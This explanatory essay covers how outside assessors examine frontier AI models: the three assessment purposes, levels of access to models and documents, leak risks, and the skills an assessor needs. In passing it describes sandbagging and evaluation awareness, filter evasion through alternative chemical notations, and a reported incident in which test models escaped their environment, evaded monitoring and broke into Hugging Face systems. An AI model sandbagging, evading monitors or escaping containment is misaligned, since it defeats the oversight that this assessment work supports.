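# Matching outside assessors' access and qualifications to the purpose of an AI safety assessment

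## Outside assessments and their three purposes

In AI safety, an outside assessment is an examination of an AI company's models, evidence or practices by someone the company does not employ. The company, called the developer, commissions or at least permits the assessment. The outside assessor may be a research group such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or an individual specialist in a field like biosecurity. Most assessments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the severe harms they could enable, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

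Developers bring in outside assessors to check the developer's own results, to test its safety claims by other methods, or to supply knowledge and staff it lacks. The purpose largely determines what access and knowledge an assessor needs. For example, an assessor checking how a developer scored a test needs the test records, while one trying to get past the filters on a released product needs the filters switched on and may not need any records.

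Public rules have started to require outside assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories must have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations, and Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on assessment protocols, scope, or what should happen to the results. Vague terminology makes this worse. Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that it lets companies carry out procedures that look rigorous but miss the real risks.

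### How a developer judges a model

A developer's safety framework is its policy for severe risks. Under a typical framework, the developer's own staff assess what a new model can do and, in a separate stage, how well the protections around it work.

The capability stage starts from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives as an example the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff then test whether the model has that ability. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A team that gives the model poor instructions or no tools may get a low score and mistake it for low ability. Refusals cause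 a similar error, since a model that declines to discuss pathogens can appear to lack knowledge of them. Developers therefore often run these tests on a helpful-only model, a version they have trained to answer every request.

If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs, to stop it from giving harmful help. The staff test the safeguards too, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

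Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the document in which it reports its tests of the model, shows the capability stage in practice. Under its own policy, Anthropic tested the model in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, meaning dangerous behaviour that the developer did not intend. In the card for a later release, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and added that METR's external testing was consistent with this. An outside group's work could be called "consistent" with a developer's conclusion if the group reran the developer's tests, applied its own tests, or read the developer's evidence and found the reasoning sound. Each would give a reader a different reason for confidence.

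Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, quotes the company's finding that the model could often tell evaluations from real use even when it didn't write that it could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which helps only when the awareness shows in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. For GPT-5, the company let several outside organisations read this text to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

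Outsiders can take part at either stage, with very different levels of access to the model. With black-box access, they see only its outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the internals or fine-tune the model (train it further). White-box access lets them see and change all of the internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside findings are more reliable when assessors have wider access and information about the developer's own methods and results. Most outside tests so far have still gone through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Charnock and colleagues describe a newer arrangement, employee-level access, which gives assessors much the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as the developer's own risk assessors have.

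### The Frontier Model Forum's scheme

The names for the three purposes come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published that August.

Confirmation means checking whether the developer's own tests were sound and support its conclusions. The assessor works within the developer's framework. The assessor may rerun a test to see whether the result is the same (replication), or examine whether the test measures what it is meant to measure (methodology review). For instance, a biology test might measure general microbiology knowledge but be a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon. In a third form, holistic review, the assessor follows the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

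Robustness testing means testing the developer's safety claims with methods the assessor chooses. In open-ended testing, the assessor uses its own tasks and scoring. The Forum's examples are METR's task suites for autonomous AI research and work by Apollo Research, another outside group, on detecting models that scheme. In adversarial testing, the assessor attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would, for example with a long conversation that gradually wears down a model's refusals. The Forum would also let sufficiently independent teams inside the developer carry out open-ended assessments, although such teams are not outside assessors.

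Supplementation means adding expertise or capacity to the developer's own assessment work. A biosecurity specialist might help design a test that the developer's staff could not design alone, or an outside team might provide extra staff during a busy period before a release. The Forum says this work is more about building assessments for internal use than evaluating safety claims. It fits poorly with the definition in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, under which external assessors verify, validate or scrutinise an organisation's internal risk assessment, because an expert who helps write that assessment is doing none of those things.

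The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its board, according to its *Our mission* page. Its *Membership* page lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says that it is describing practices its members use or are considering, and that no prescribed standards exist. It promised a later publication to map its terms onto the established vocabulary of verification and validation, but its *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, lists no such document. The scheme is still a reasonable way to sort assessments, since anyone can check it against real cases. The Forum's advice on how much assessors need to see calls for more caution, because its members bear the burden of every disclosure.

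The line between two of the purposes is also unclear. The Forum lists methodological diversity, such as techniques borrowed from software security, both as a benefit of robustness testing and as a form of supplementation. The same assessor using the same technique could be doing either, so the distinction has to depend on something other than the technique.

### Two other ways of sorting the work

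OpenAI sorts outside assessments by what it asks the assessors to do. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own claim about a capability. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI measured and interpreted a risk. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field and report their judgements through surveys.

Independent evaluation lines up fairly well with the Forum's purpose of robustness testing, methodology review with confirmation, and probing with supplementation. OpenAI's account of its gpt-oss models, whose weights it released for anyone to download, illustrates the match between methodology review and confirmation. The safety question was whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model to a dangerous level of capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI ran that experiment itself, then asked outsiders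 to review its methods and results, which it calls confirmation. It didn't ask them to repeat the work because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to do so.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's categories fit the Forum's worse, and a reader who relies on the labels will sort some assessments wrongly. The Forum treats red teaming, the structured attack on safeguards, as half of robustness testing, whereas OpenAI keeps it separate from all three of its forms. OpenAI's list has no separate category for replication. OpenAI also writes that independent evaluations "supplement" its internal ones, but the Forum uses that word for a different purpose.

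In his notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, makes a different distinction, between fact generation and evidence analysis. His examples of fact generation are METR's tests for dangerous capabilities and attempts to break into a developer's computer systems. His example of evidence analysis is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in which METR judged what conclusions the existing findings supported.

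Shlegeris thinks producing evidence and weighing it probably call for different skills, and he doubts that any one organisation should do both. He expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter during the most dangerous period, with developers reporting the rest. Whoever weighs all the evidence would then be several steps removed from whoever produced any single piece, and would gain little from being in the same organisation. He finds it odd that much of the auditing literature treats the two tasks as one.

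One of the works Shlegeris names is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of models, systems and the organisations that operate them. An audit, as the paper defines it, includes both and relies on deep, secure access to non-public information. Shlegeris is right that this combines unlike tasks. But the paper also proposes subcontracting and consortia where one auditor lacks the expertise, so separate specialists could still do each kind of work. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one project should include both.

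Shlegeris's distinction divides confirmation in two, because rerunning a test produces a new fact, while reading the test's design or the argument built on it does not. The table compares the three schemes. Shlegeris classified capability evaluations, attacks on safeguards and reviews of developers' reports; the entries for replication and expert panels follow from his terms.

| What the assessor does | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | Shlegeris |
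|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's test | Confirmation | No separate form | Fact generation |
| Reviews the test's design | Confirmation | Methodology review | Evidence analysis |
| Reviews the argument from results to decision | Confirmation | Methodology review, in part | Evidence analysis |
| Measures capabilities by a method of its own | Robustness testing | Independent evaluation | Fact generation |
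| Attacks the safeguards | Robustness testing | Red teaming, outside the three forms | Fact generation |
| Tries expert tasks and reports ratings to the developer | Supplementation | Expert probing | Fact generation |

The right-hand column is a good guide to the skills an assessment needs, but it is of little use for identifying the assessment's purpose, since four of its six entries are the same. For example, a capability test generates facts whether it challenges the developer or helps it.

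### Telling the purposes apart

It works better to ask whose claim the assessor is examining, whose method produces the evidence, and who relies on the answer.

Confirmation and robustness testing both examine a developer's claim, in that the assessor's findings could contradict a conclusion the developer holds or plans to publish. In supplementation, the developer has not yet reached a conclusion and will base it partly on the assessor's findings. This difference also explains why the Forum lists methodological diversity twice. A technique borrowed from security serves robustness testing when the assessor applies it to the developer's finished claim, and supplementation when the developer's staff use it to reach a claim.

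The method belongs to whoever chose the tasks, conditions and scoring. If the developer chose them, an assessor can find errors in how the test was run or in what the developer concluded from it. The assessor can easily miss a danger the test wasn't built to detect, although a good methodology review may point out the gap. If the assessor chose them, the assessor can find such a danger but may not establish whether the developer's original numbers were right.

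Reliance is the easiest of these purposes to overlook. A developer that hires a virologist can usually judge for itself whether the advice was useful, but people outside the company are less able to judge. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether promised safeguards exist but mostly cannot see the evidence. They have to trust that the developer did not shape the assessment, so the assessor's independence matters far more when they are the ones relying on the result.

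The terms of publication are a useful clue to an assessment's purpose. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrower right to redact specified sensitive information. The assessor would otherwise keep editorial control of the report and would state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Shlegeris also suggests asking whether a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report does not state. If it does, readers are relying partly on the assessor's judgement and honesty. He does not regard that as improper, since it lets a company share secrets with an assessor that it could not share with the public.

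Sometimes the answers point to different purposes. The assessment then probably serves two purposes, and it needs the access and the people that each requires.

### Three hard cases

During its assessments of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of its assistant that carries out tasks, OpenAI gave specialists a helpful-only model and had them work through biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their work mainly served supplementation, because the scores went into OpenAI's own deployment assessment and OpenAI drew the overall conclusion. It also resembled robustness testing, since the specialists chose the tasks and, according to OpenAI, stress-tested its claims about how much the model could help a novice. The same scenarios on the same model would have counted as robustness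 testing if the specialists had written their own verdict and been free to say that OpenAI was wrong. As it is, readers of the system cards should treat the scores as part of OpenAI's evidence and look elsewhere for a second opinion on it.

An outside team that reruns the developer's test and then alters it changes purpose partway through, and the change is easy to miss. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50% on a test of autonomous AI research and reports that its model scored 42%. The outside team runs the same test and gets 43%. This is confirmation, because both the claim and the method are the developer's. The team then rewords the prompts and finds that scores range from 38% to 47%. This is still confirmation, because the team is checking whether the reported score reflects the model or one particular wording of the prompts. The Forum mentions that replication can reveal this sensitivity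 to small changes in prompts.

The team then gives the model better tools and more attempts, and the score rises to 61%. The team is now doing its own elicitation instead of using the developer's method. It is also checking whether the model lacks the dangerous ability, rather than whether it scored 42% on this test. The 61% does not show that the developer misreported anything, but it counts heavily against the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. Readers given only the 61% would blame the developer for the wrong mistake, and if the report stopped at 43%, they would be reassured that the model lacked the ability before anyone had tested for it.

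The rerun and the altered test also require different access and expertise. The rerun requires a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and the scoring rules. The altered test may require a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune, along with people who are good at elicitation. A developer that agreed only to a rerun may not have provided any of these.

The test is hardest to meet in an investigation after an incident. In July 2026, models inside OpenAI exploited a weakness in the closed environment where the company was testing them, evaded its monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents (models that act through tools over many steps) had behaved. The investigators chose how to analyse the records,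 which came from OpenAI. They had to ask how the company had put its datasets together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

An investigation like this serves all three purposes. When investigators check the developer's statements about the incident, they are confirming. When they reconstruct events through their own analysis and compare the result with the developer's explanation, the work is closer to robustness testing. If their findings also help the developer's staff repair the monitoring, they are supplementing too. The public, the company that was attacked and the developer all rely on the result.

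Unlike other assessments, an investigation begins with an open question, "what happened?", rather than a claim to examine. Claims emerge as the work goes on. Once an investigator asks, for example, whether a monitor raised an alarm at a given moment, they can apply the three questions again to work out which logs and engineers to consult. But they can't use the three questions to predict on the first day which specific questions will come up, so a list of permitted records drawn up before the work starts is likely to leave out some that matter.

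## What access consists of and how much to grant

An outside assessor needs three things from a developer: use of the model, information about it, and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats these as separate parts of access because a developer can grant a lot of one and little of another. For instance, a developer might provide a helpful-only model but allow only five days to test it. Increasing any of the three lets the assessor learn more, but it also burdens the developer, usually by taking up staff time or raising the risk that secrets leak.

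### Use of the model

If a developer grants no access before release, assessors have to test the commercial product as any customer would. This exposes nothing beyond what the developer already sells, but the product's safeguards hide how much the model itself can do, and request limits may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Any danger the assessors find is also in a product the public can already use.

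The paper defines black-box access before release fairly broadly. Besides prompting the model and reading its answers, an assessor may get a helpful-only version, copies saved at different points in training, the chain of thought, and the ability to turn the classifiers on and off. Classifiers are separate models that filter inputs and outputs, and testing with them off and then on shows how much they block. The chain of thought helps an assessor tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. However, assessors can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of. Prompting is also an unreliable way to find backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

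Even query access lets a competitor collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary API. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, rates each type of access against risks such as theft and tampering. It rates querying as a medium risk for theft and a high risk for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), because an attacker can study which requests the model refuses.

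With grey-box access, an assessor can also read some of the numbers behind a model's answers, including the scores it gives every possible next word, which determine its probability of choosing each one. Suppose a model picks the right one-word answer to a question 30% of the time. An assessor would have to ask about 900 times to measure that rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, but could read it from the probabilities after a single query. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning the model on the assessor's own data, which can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach and so gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. This access carries more risk for the developer. Someone with the probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design, and notes on how an assessor got round a filter would be useful to a criminal.

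White-box access lets assessors see the model's activations (its internal states as it processes text) and its gradients (how its output would change if those states changed). Assessors can alter the activations directly, look for signs of dishonesty in them, choose their own training objective, and study the filters apart from the model. These methods have uncovered behaviours that prompting missed, but the evidence comes from models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public. As of January 2026, the paper had found no outside assessor who had tried white-box access on a closed model. This level of access also carries the greatest risk of theft, because an assessor could use the internals to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights.

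The scale from black-box to white-box combines reading a model's internals with changing them. Hurel and colleagues separate the two and find that changing them carries the most risk, since it lets someone plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. They count fine-tuning as a change, so an assessor with grey-box access already has some of the riskiest kind of access. This matters less if the assessor fine-tunes an isolated copy, which is among the controls they recommend, because the released product stays the same.

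### Information about the model

The paper divides non-public information into four kinds and describes three levels of disclosure for each. The table lists the main items each level adds.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics left out; sensitive topics left in | Share of sensitive data; estimates of how much got past the filters | Full breakdown of the data; how the developer selected or generated it |
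| Deployment settings | System prompt; the tools the model can use | Non-public tool settings; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them | Error rates, thresholds and design | The classifiers themselves; the prompts used to train and attack them |

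An outline of the training data gives an assessor a rough idea of what the model may have learned. The proportions of each type of data, and estimates of how much unwanted material got past the filters, help the assessor decide what to test. For example, if a developer removed virology papers but its filters worked poorly in some languages, the assessor would test the model in those languages. With a full breakdown and a way to query the data, the assessor could check directly whether the papers were gone. A full breakdown also shows competitors how the developer builds its datasets, which they could copy.

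Deployment settings help an assessor interpret a failure. For example, a model may decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) forbids the subject. Tool and sampling settings show what the released product will be able to do. The design of the surrounding software also matters because it can greatly change performance even when the model stays the same. But developers regard that design as a commercial secret, and an attacker could search it for weak points.

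The lowest level of access to a developer's own tests may be only a yes or no answer. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That rules out an open conflict but does not show whether the internal tests were sound. Details of the methods and sample sizes let an assessor judge how far to trust a result. With full reports and transcripts, an assessor can see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and whether the developer reported only the scores it got with safeguards on. Transcripts may also contain dangerous details about pathogens or working attacks, so the paper suggests cutting whatever is not central to the results and restricting the most hazardous reports to assessors with strong security.

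Safeguard information is the most awkward to share because it helps attackers as well as assessors. An assessor can learn what protections exist from a list, see where a filter is likely to fail from its error rates and thresholds, and test for those failures systematically with direct access to the classifiers. If this material leaked, attackers could skip most of the work of finding weaknesses.

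### Time

With one to three weeks before release, assessors can run public benchmarks and known attacks, and will probably find the obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design a new test, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or repeat a run that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do all of this and repeat tests often enough to separate a real effect from chance.

Longer assessments take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Their results can also be less informative about the released model. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an assessor who starts four weeks early may test a version that differs from the one the public gets. Repeating a few key tests on the final version would limit this problem, if the developer leaves a few days for them.

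Assessors may also need access again later to repeat an old result, which requires the same version of the model even if the developer has since replaced it. But Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its purpose as a security risk, since an attacker could use a forgotten account unnoticed. They recommend credentials that expire automatically. The developer can meet both needs by keeping the old version and issuing new credentials when someone has a reason to use it.

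### Why one part cannot replace another

*Expanding External Access* allows developers to make up for some limits on one part of access by granting more of another. A developer worried about its design secrets could offer deeper access to the model and fewer documents. A developer that cannot give assessors several weeks could let them see the model's output probabilities, so that they need fewer samples.

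Trades like these work only for certain questions. Probabilities save a great deal of time on the one-word answer above, but much less when the question is whether a model can complete a two-day hacking task, because success depends on thousands of choices in sequence and the assessor has to let the model run. Documents have limits too. According to the paper, some backdoors would be very hard to find by prompting alone, even for an assessor with the whole training dataset. An assessor could also query a model for a year without learning whether the developer left out an unfavourable run or how it scored its own test.

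The value of other forms of access depends on how much time the assessor has to use them. A long internal report is of little use to a team with five days, and a team with more kinds of model access needs more time to use them. A developer can therefore grant a lot of access but too little time for the assessor to answer the question.

### The three access levels

The paper combines the parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. It suggests when each level might be appropriate, using the EU's term "systemic risk" for the large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.

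| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control of the filters | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds full activations and gradients, custom training objectives and the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods, tool settings and sampling settings | Adds full reports and transcripts, a breakdown of training data and filter thresholds |
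| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step-changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

The levels are useful shorthand, but the labels can mislead. The paper describes AL1 as giving assessors minimal time, too little to rerun tests or design their own. Yet it sets the minimum for both AL1 and AL2 at 20 business days, which it elsewhere treats as enough time to rerun tests and design new ones. This is probably because the levels both describe how deep access goes and interpret the EU's Code of Practice, from which the 20 days come. Actual assessments have often been much shorter. Outside assessors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5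 had about a week, and the paper found no case in which assessors had more than 20 business days. A week of black-box testing therefore falls below the lowest level.

"Minimal information" is also a loose description of AL1, because AL1 includes the design and error rates of the safeguards, which the paper's own scheme classes as substantial. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but move the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2. A report that mentions only "AL1 access" would therefore leave readers unsure whether the assessor could read the model's chain of thought.

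A more serious limitation is that the levels are based on the risk of the release, regardless of the assessment's purpose. For example, someone checking a developer's scoring may need AL3 information but hardly any use of the model. The paper says developers can grant different levels for different parts, and reporting the level for each part would give readers far more information than a single grade.

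### The argument for granting only what is necessary

Hurel and colleagues recommend that assessors request only the access their evaluation needs, and that developers make it technically difficult to extract anything more. Computer security has the same principle, called least privilege. The Frontier Model Forum similarly wants assessments to be secure and fit for purpose. The reasoning behind such advice has three premises:

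1. Every grant of access has costs.
2. Assessments with different purposes need different evidence, and so different access.
3. Access beyond what the purpose needs adds nothing to the assessment.

If all three are true, extra access has drawbacks and no benefit, so the developer should withhold it. By the same argument, the developer should not grant less than the purpose needs, because the assessment then cannot answer its question. Hurel and colleagues say that developers must still provide adequate access. Their project had Google's support, and staff from AI developers took part in its workshops alongside assessors and security specialists. It would be unwise to let developers alone define what access is "necessary".

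Assessments with different purposes need different evidence. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, requests two kinds of model for its own assessments. One is as close as possible to the public version, with its safeguards on. The other has no safety filters or safety training, so that assessors can see what a user could do after getting past them.

### Leaks, misuse and staff time

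The best evidence for the danger of leaks comes from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequately restricting access. The full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Of the main examples that Hurel and colleagues give, this is the only one in which a developer had given outsiders a model to study. The others include a Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, stolen credentials for a sales chatbot, and a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples need not involve outside assessments and that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. Companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that assessors are safe. Even so, the known incidents are more a reason to avoid giving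 out copies of a model than a reason to avoid outside assessment in general.

Controlled interfaces prevent assessors from copying a model's weights directly. The model stays on the developer's servers, and assessors use selected grey-box or even white-box tools through an API. The developer can log every session, limit what leaves the system and set accounts to expire. Some leakage remains possible, because enough probabilities or activations may reveal parts of the model's design.

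Developers can let assessors read documents in secure rooms on the company's premises, sometimes with an escort and after personnel screening, as is routine in other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose that AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share. That would protect the secrets, but the assessor would have to rely on the summary. The Hugging Face investigators' trouble with unreliable AI agents is a reason to use AI summaries only for material that outsiders can't see in any other way.

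A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. In principle, an assessor could run secret tests on a secret model there without either party seeing the other's material. *Expanding External Access* reports that such tools still need to become more efficient at large computations, and that enclaves require every party to be online at the same time. Enclaves are therefore not yet a dependable way to give assessors white-box access at scale.

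Misuse is harder to prevent by technical means. A malicious assessor with a helpful-only model could ask it for help with a cyberattack, and an interface would pass on the request like any other. Vetting, session logs and short periods of access are better protections. Honest assessors can also cause harm by carrying know-how from one developer to another, since many work for several companies. Contracts can forbid this, but it is hard to tell what someone has remembered.

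Another drawback of granting access, according to the paper, is that the developer's reputation may suffer if worrying behaviour becomes public. This should carry little weight in deciding how much access to grant, because finding such behaviour is one purpose of the assessment. A developer that limits access to avoid embarrassment is putting its reputation ahead of the people who rely on the result.

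The most certain drawback of granting access is the staff time it takes. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and watch over sensitive material, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest. Most remedies for leaks and misuse add to this work. A single contact person would help, and so would standard terms that avoid negotiating each assessment from scratch.

Granting access therefore burdens the developer, as the argument requires, but the burden varies widely, from almost none for a yes-or-no statement about test results to a heavy one for permission to change the weights. Remedies reduce the burden of some kinds of access far more than others. Once a developer has built a secure interface for one assessor, it can offer the same tools to the next with little added burden, so it has less reason to refuse.

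### When extra access is worth having

The claim that access beyond what an assessor needs adds nothing is the weakest of the three. It is true by definition if "need" covers everything that could change the assessor's conclusion. In practice, someone has to list the access needed, and even if they could foresee every question, the list may leave out access that makes the rest believable.

An assessor needs access to all of a developer's safety test transcripts to draw a fair sample, even if there is time to read only a few. Suppose a developer has 400 transcripts, 20 of which show a serious problem, and the assessor has time to read 20. If the assessor chooses at random, the chance of reading at least one that shows a serious problem is about 65%. With time for 60, the chance rises to about 96%. If the developer chooses which transcripts the assessor reads, the chance may be zero.

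Access to the unread transcripts is useful because readers may doubt the developer's selection. It would be much less useful if the developer were using the assessor's findings only for its own work, since the developer has little reason to deceive itself. The value of access beyond what the assessment strictly needs therefore depends on who relies on the result and how much assurance they want.

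In other cases, extra access does not help. An assessor who is only checking whether the developer added up its scores correctly has no use for gradients. Documents beyond what a team has time to read are useful only as a pool to sample from. The argument for granting only the necessary access holds if "necessary" includes whatever the assessor needs to check that the developer chose fairly what to share.

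### How the stakes change the amount

Two assessments with the same purpose can need different amounts of access. In the earlier example, better elicitation took a model from 42% to 61%, past the 50% threshold. If another model scores 12%, a similar gain of 19 points would take it to 31%, well below the threshold. Black-box testing might be enough to support the developer's conclusion about the second model, but only if that model was neither refusing nor sandbagging. For the first, assessors would want to fine-tune the model and would need time to improve their methods, because a modest error could reverse the decision.

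How much access to grant also depends on how sure readers need to be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit can justify. These are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe what the assessor receives. At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion.

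Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. For the most advanced companies, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, with more non-public information and less reliance on company statements. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They want access to be proportional to the audit's scope and the assurance sought, and the kinds of access they list include staff interviews, governance records and the allocation of computing power. The three-part taxonomy mostly leaves these out because it is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. Auditors examining how a company makes decisions could therefore have full AL3 access and still lack the records they need.

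The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) also leaves the amount of access partly open. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. It does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Developers must also provide training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk and the method. For monitoring after release, they must give outside assessors access to the model's chain of thought and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

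The Code refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which the paper matches with AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. The paper presents AL1 as the least that the Code requires, but concedes that the Code is open to interpretation and that meeting best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that AL1 is the minimum. It lists activations, gradients and logits (the scores behind the probabilities), all of which go beyond AL1, among the Code's examples of adequate access. A developer that offers black-box access for a model with a large jump in capability should not assume it has met the Code's standard.

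Regulators may be able to demand more access than developers would offer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, describes draft rules on how the European Commission can evaluate models under the AI Act. The rules would let the Commission ask for model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. The Act itself mentions only APIs and further technical means, including source code. The rules were still a draft in April 2026. If adopted unchanged, they would set an upper limit on what the Commission could ask for, but it would still have to decide how much access each evaluation needed.

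The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, instead ties access to the property being tested. *Expanding External Access* quotes it as requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". To test a claim about a released product's filters, assessors might need only the product with those filters on, while a claim about the most the model can do would require a version without them. The standard also recommends giving assessors system prompts, training details, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant, and letting them fine-tune the model if its users can.

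The developer and the assessor may disagree about whether access is sufficient. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has a policy of disclosing which versions of the model it could use and for how long. If it considers the access insufficient, it says so in its public report and explains the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. Readers can then discount the result, but the disclosure does not give the assessor the missing access, and it may not reach the public until the model is on sale.

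## What qualifies an assessor

Full access is of little use to an assessor who lacks the skills to use it. A virologist may get poor answers from a model because nobody gave it the right tools, while an expert at prompting may get a fluent laboratory protocol and not notice that it wouldn't work. Qualification has six separate parts: knowledge of the risk domain, skill in elicitation, command of test design and statistics, experience in judging safety arguments, the ability to protect and contain what the developer hands over, and independence. Very few people have all six, and most assessments need some of them far more than others.

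### What each skill makes possible

Knowledge of the risk domain helps an assessor think of attacks and judge answers. For example, the Frontier Model Forum mentions alternative notations for chemical compounds. A filter may catch a compound's common name but miss it in another notation, and a tester without chemistry training is unlikely to try one. If a model then describes a synthesis with one impossible step, a layperson may record a dangerous success where a chemist would mark a failure.

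An assessor skilled in elicitation can tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the set-up was poor. For example, when a model fails a long hacking exercise, this assessor might read the log and find that the model solved the hardest part, then lost its work because the software cut off long outputs. The assessor would then fix the software and run the exercise again. A security specialist who has never built such software may know what the attack involves and still report that the model can't do it.

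Test design is about whether a test measures the right thing. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A good reviewer asks whether success shows that the model can attack real networks or only that it can solve puzzles. Assessors need statistics just as much. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 failures in a row. An assessor who can't work this out may accept "no successes" as proof that the model lacks the ability.

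Judging a safety argument is a different skill. A developer might argue that its agents don't evade monitoring because the monitor has never caught one doing so. An experienced reviewer will see that the record would look the same if agents had evaded the monitor. The reviewer can then ask for a test in which staff plant evasions and count how many the monitor catches. The developer's mistake is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Forum lists as a common flaw in such arguments, along with circular reasoning and overconfidence about what attackers cannot do.

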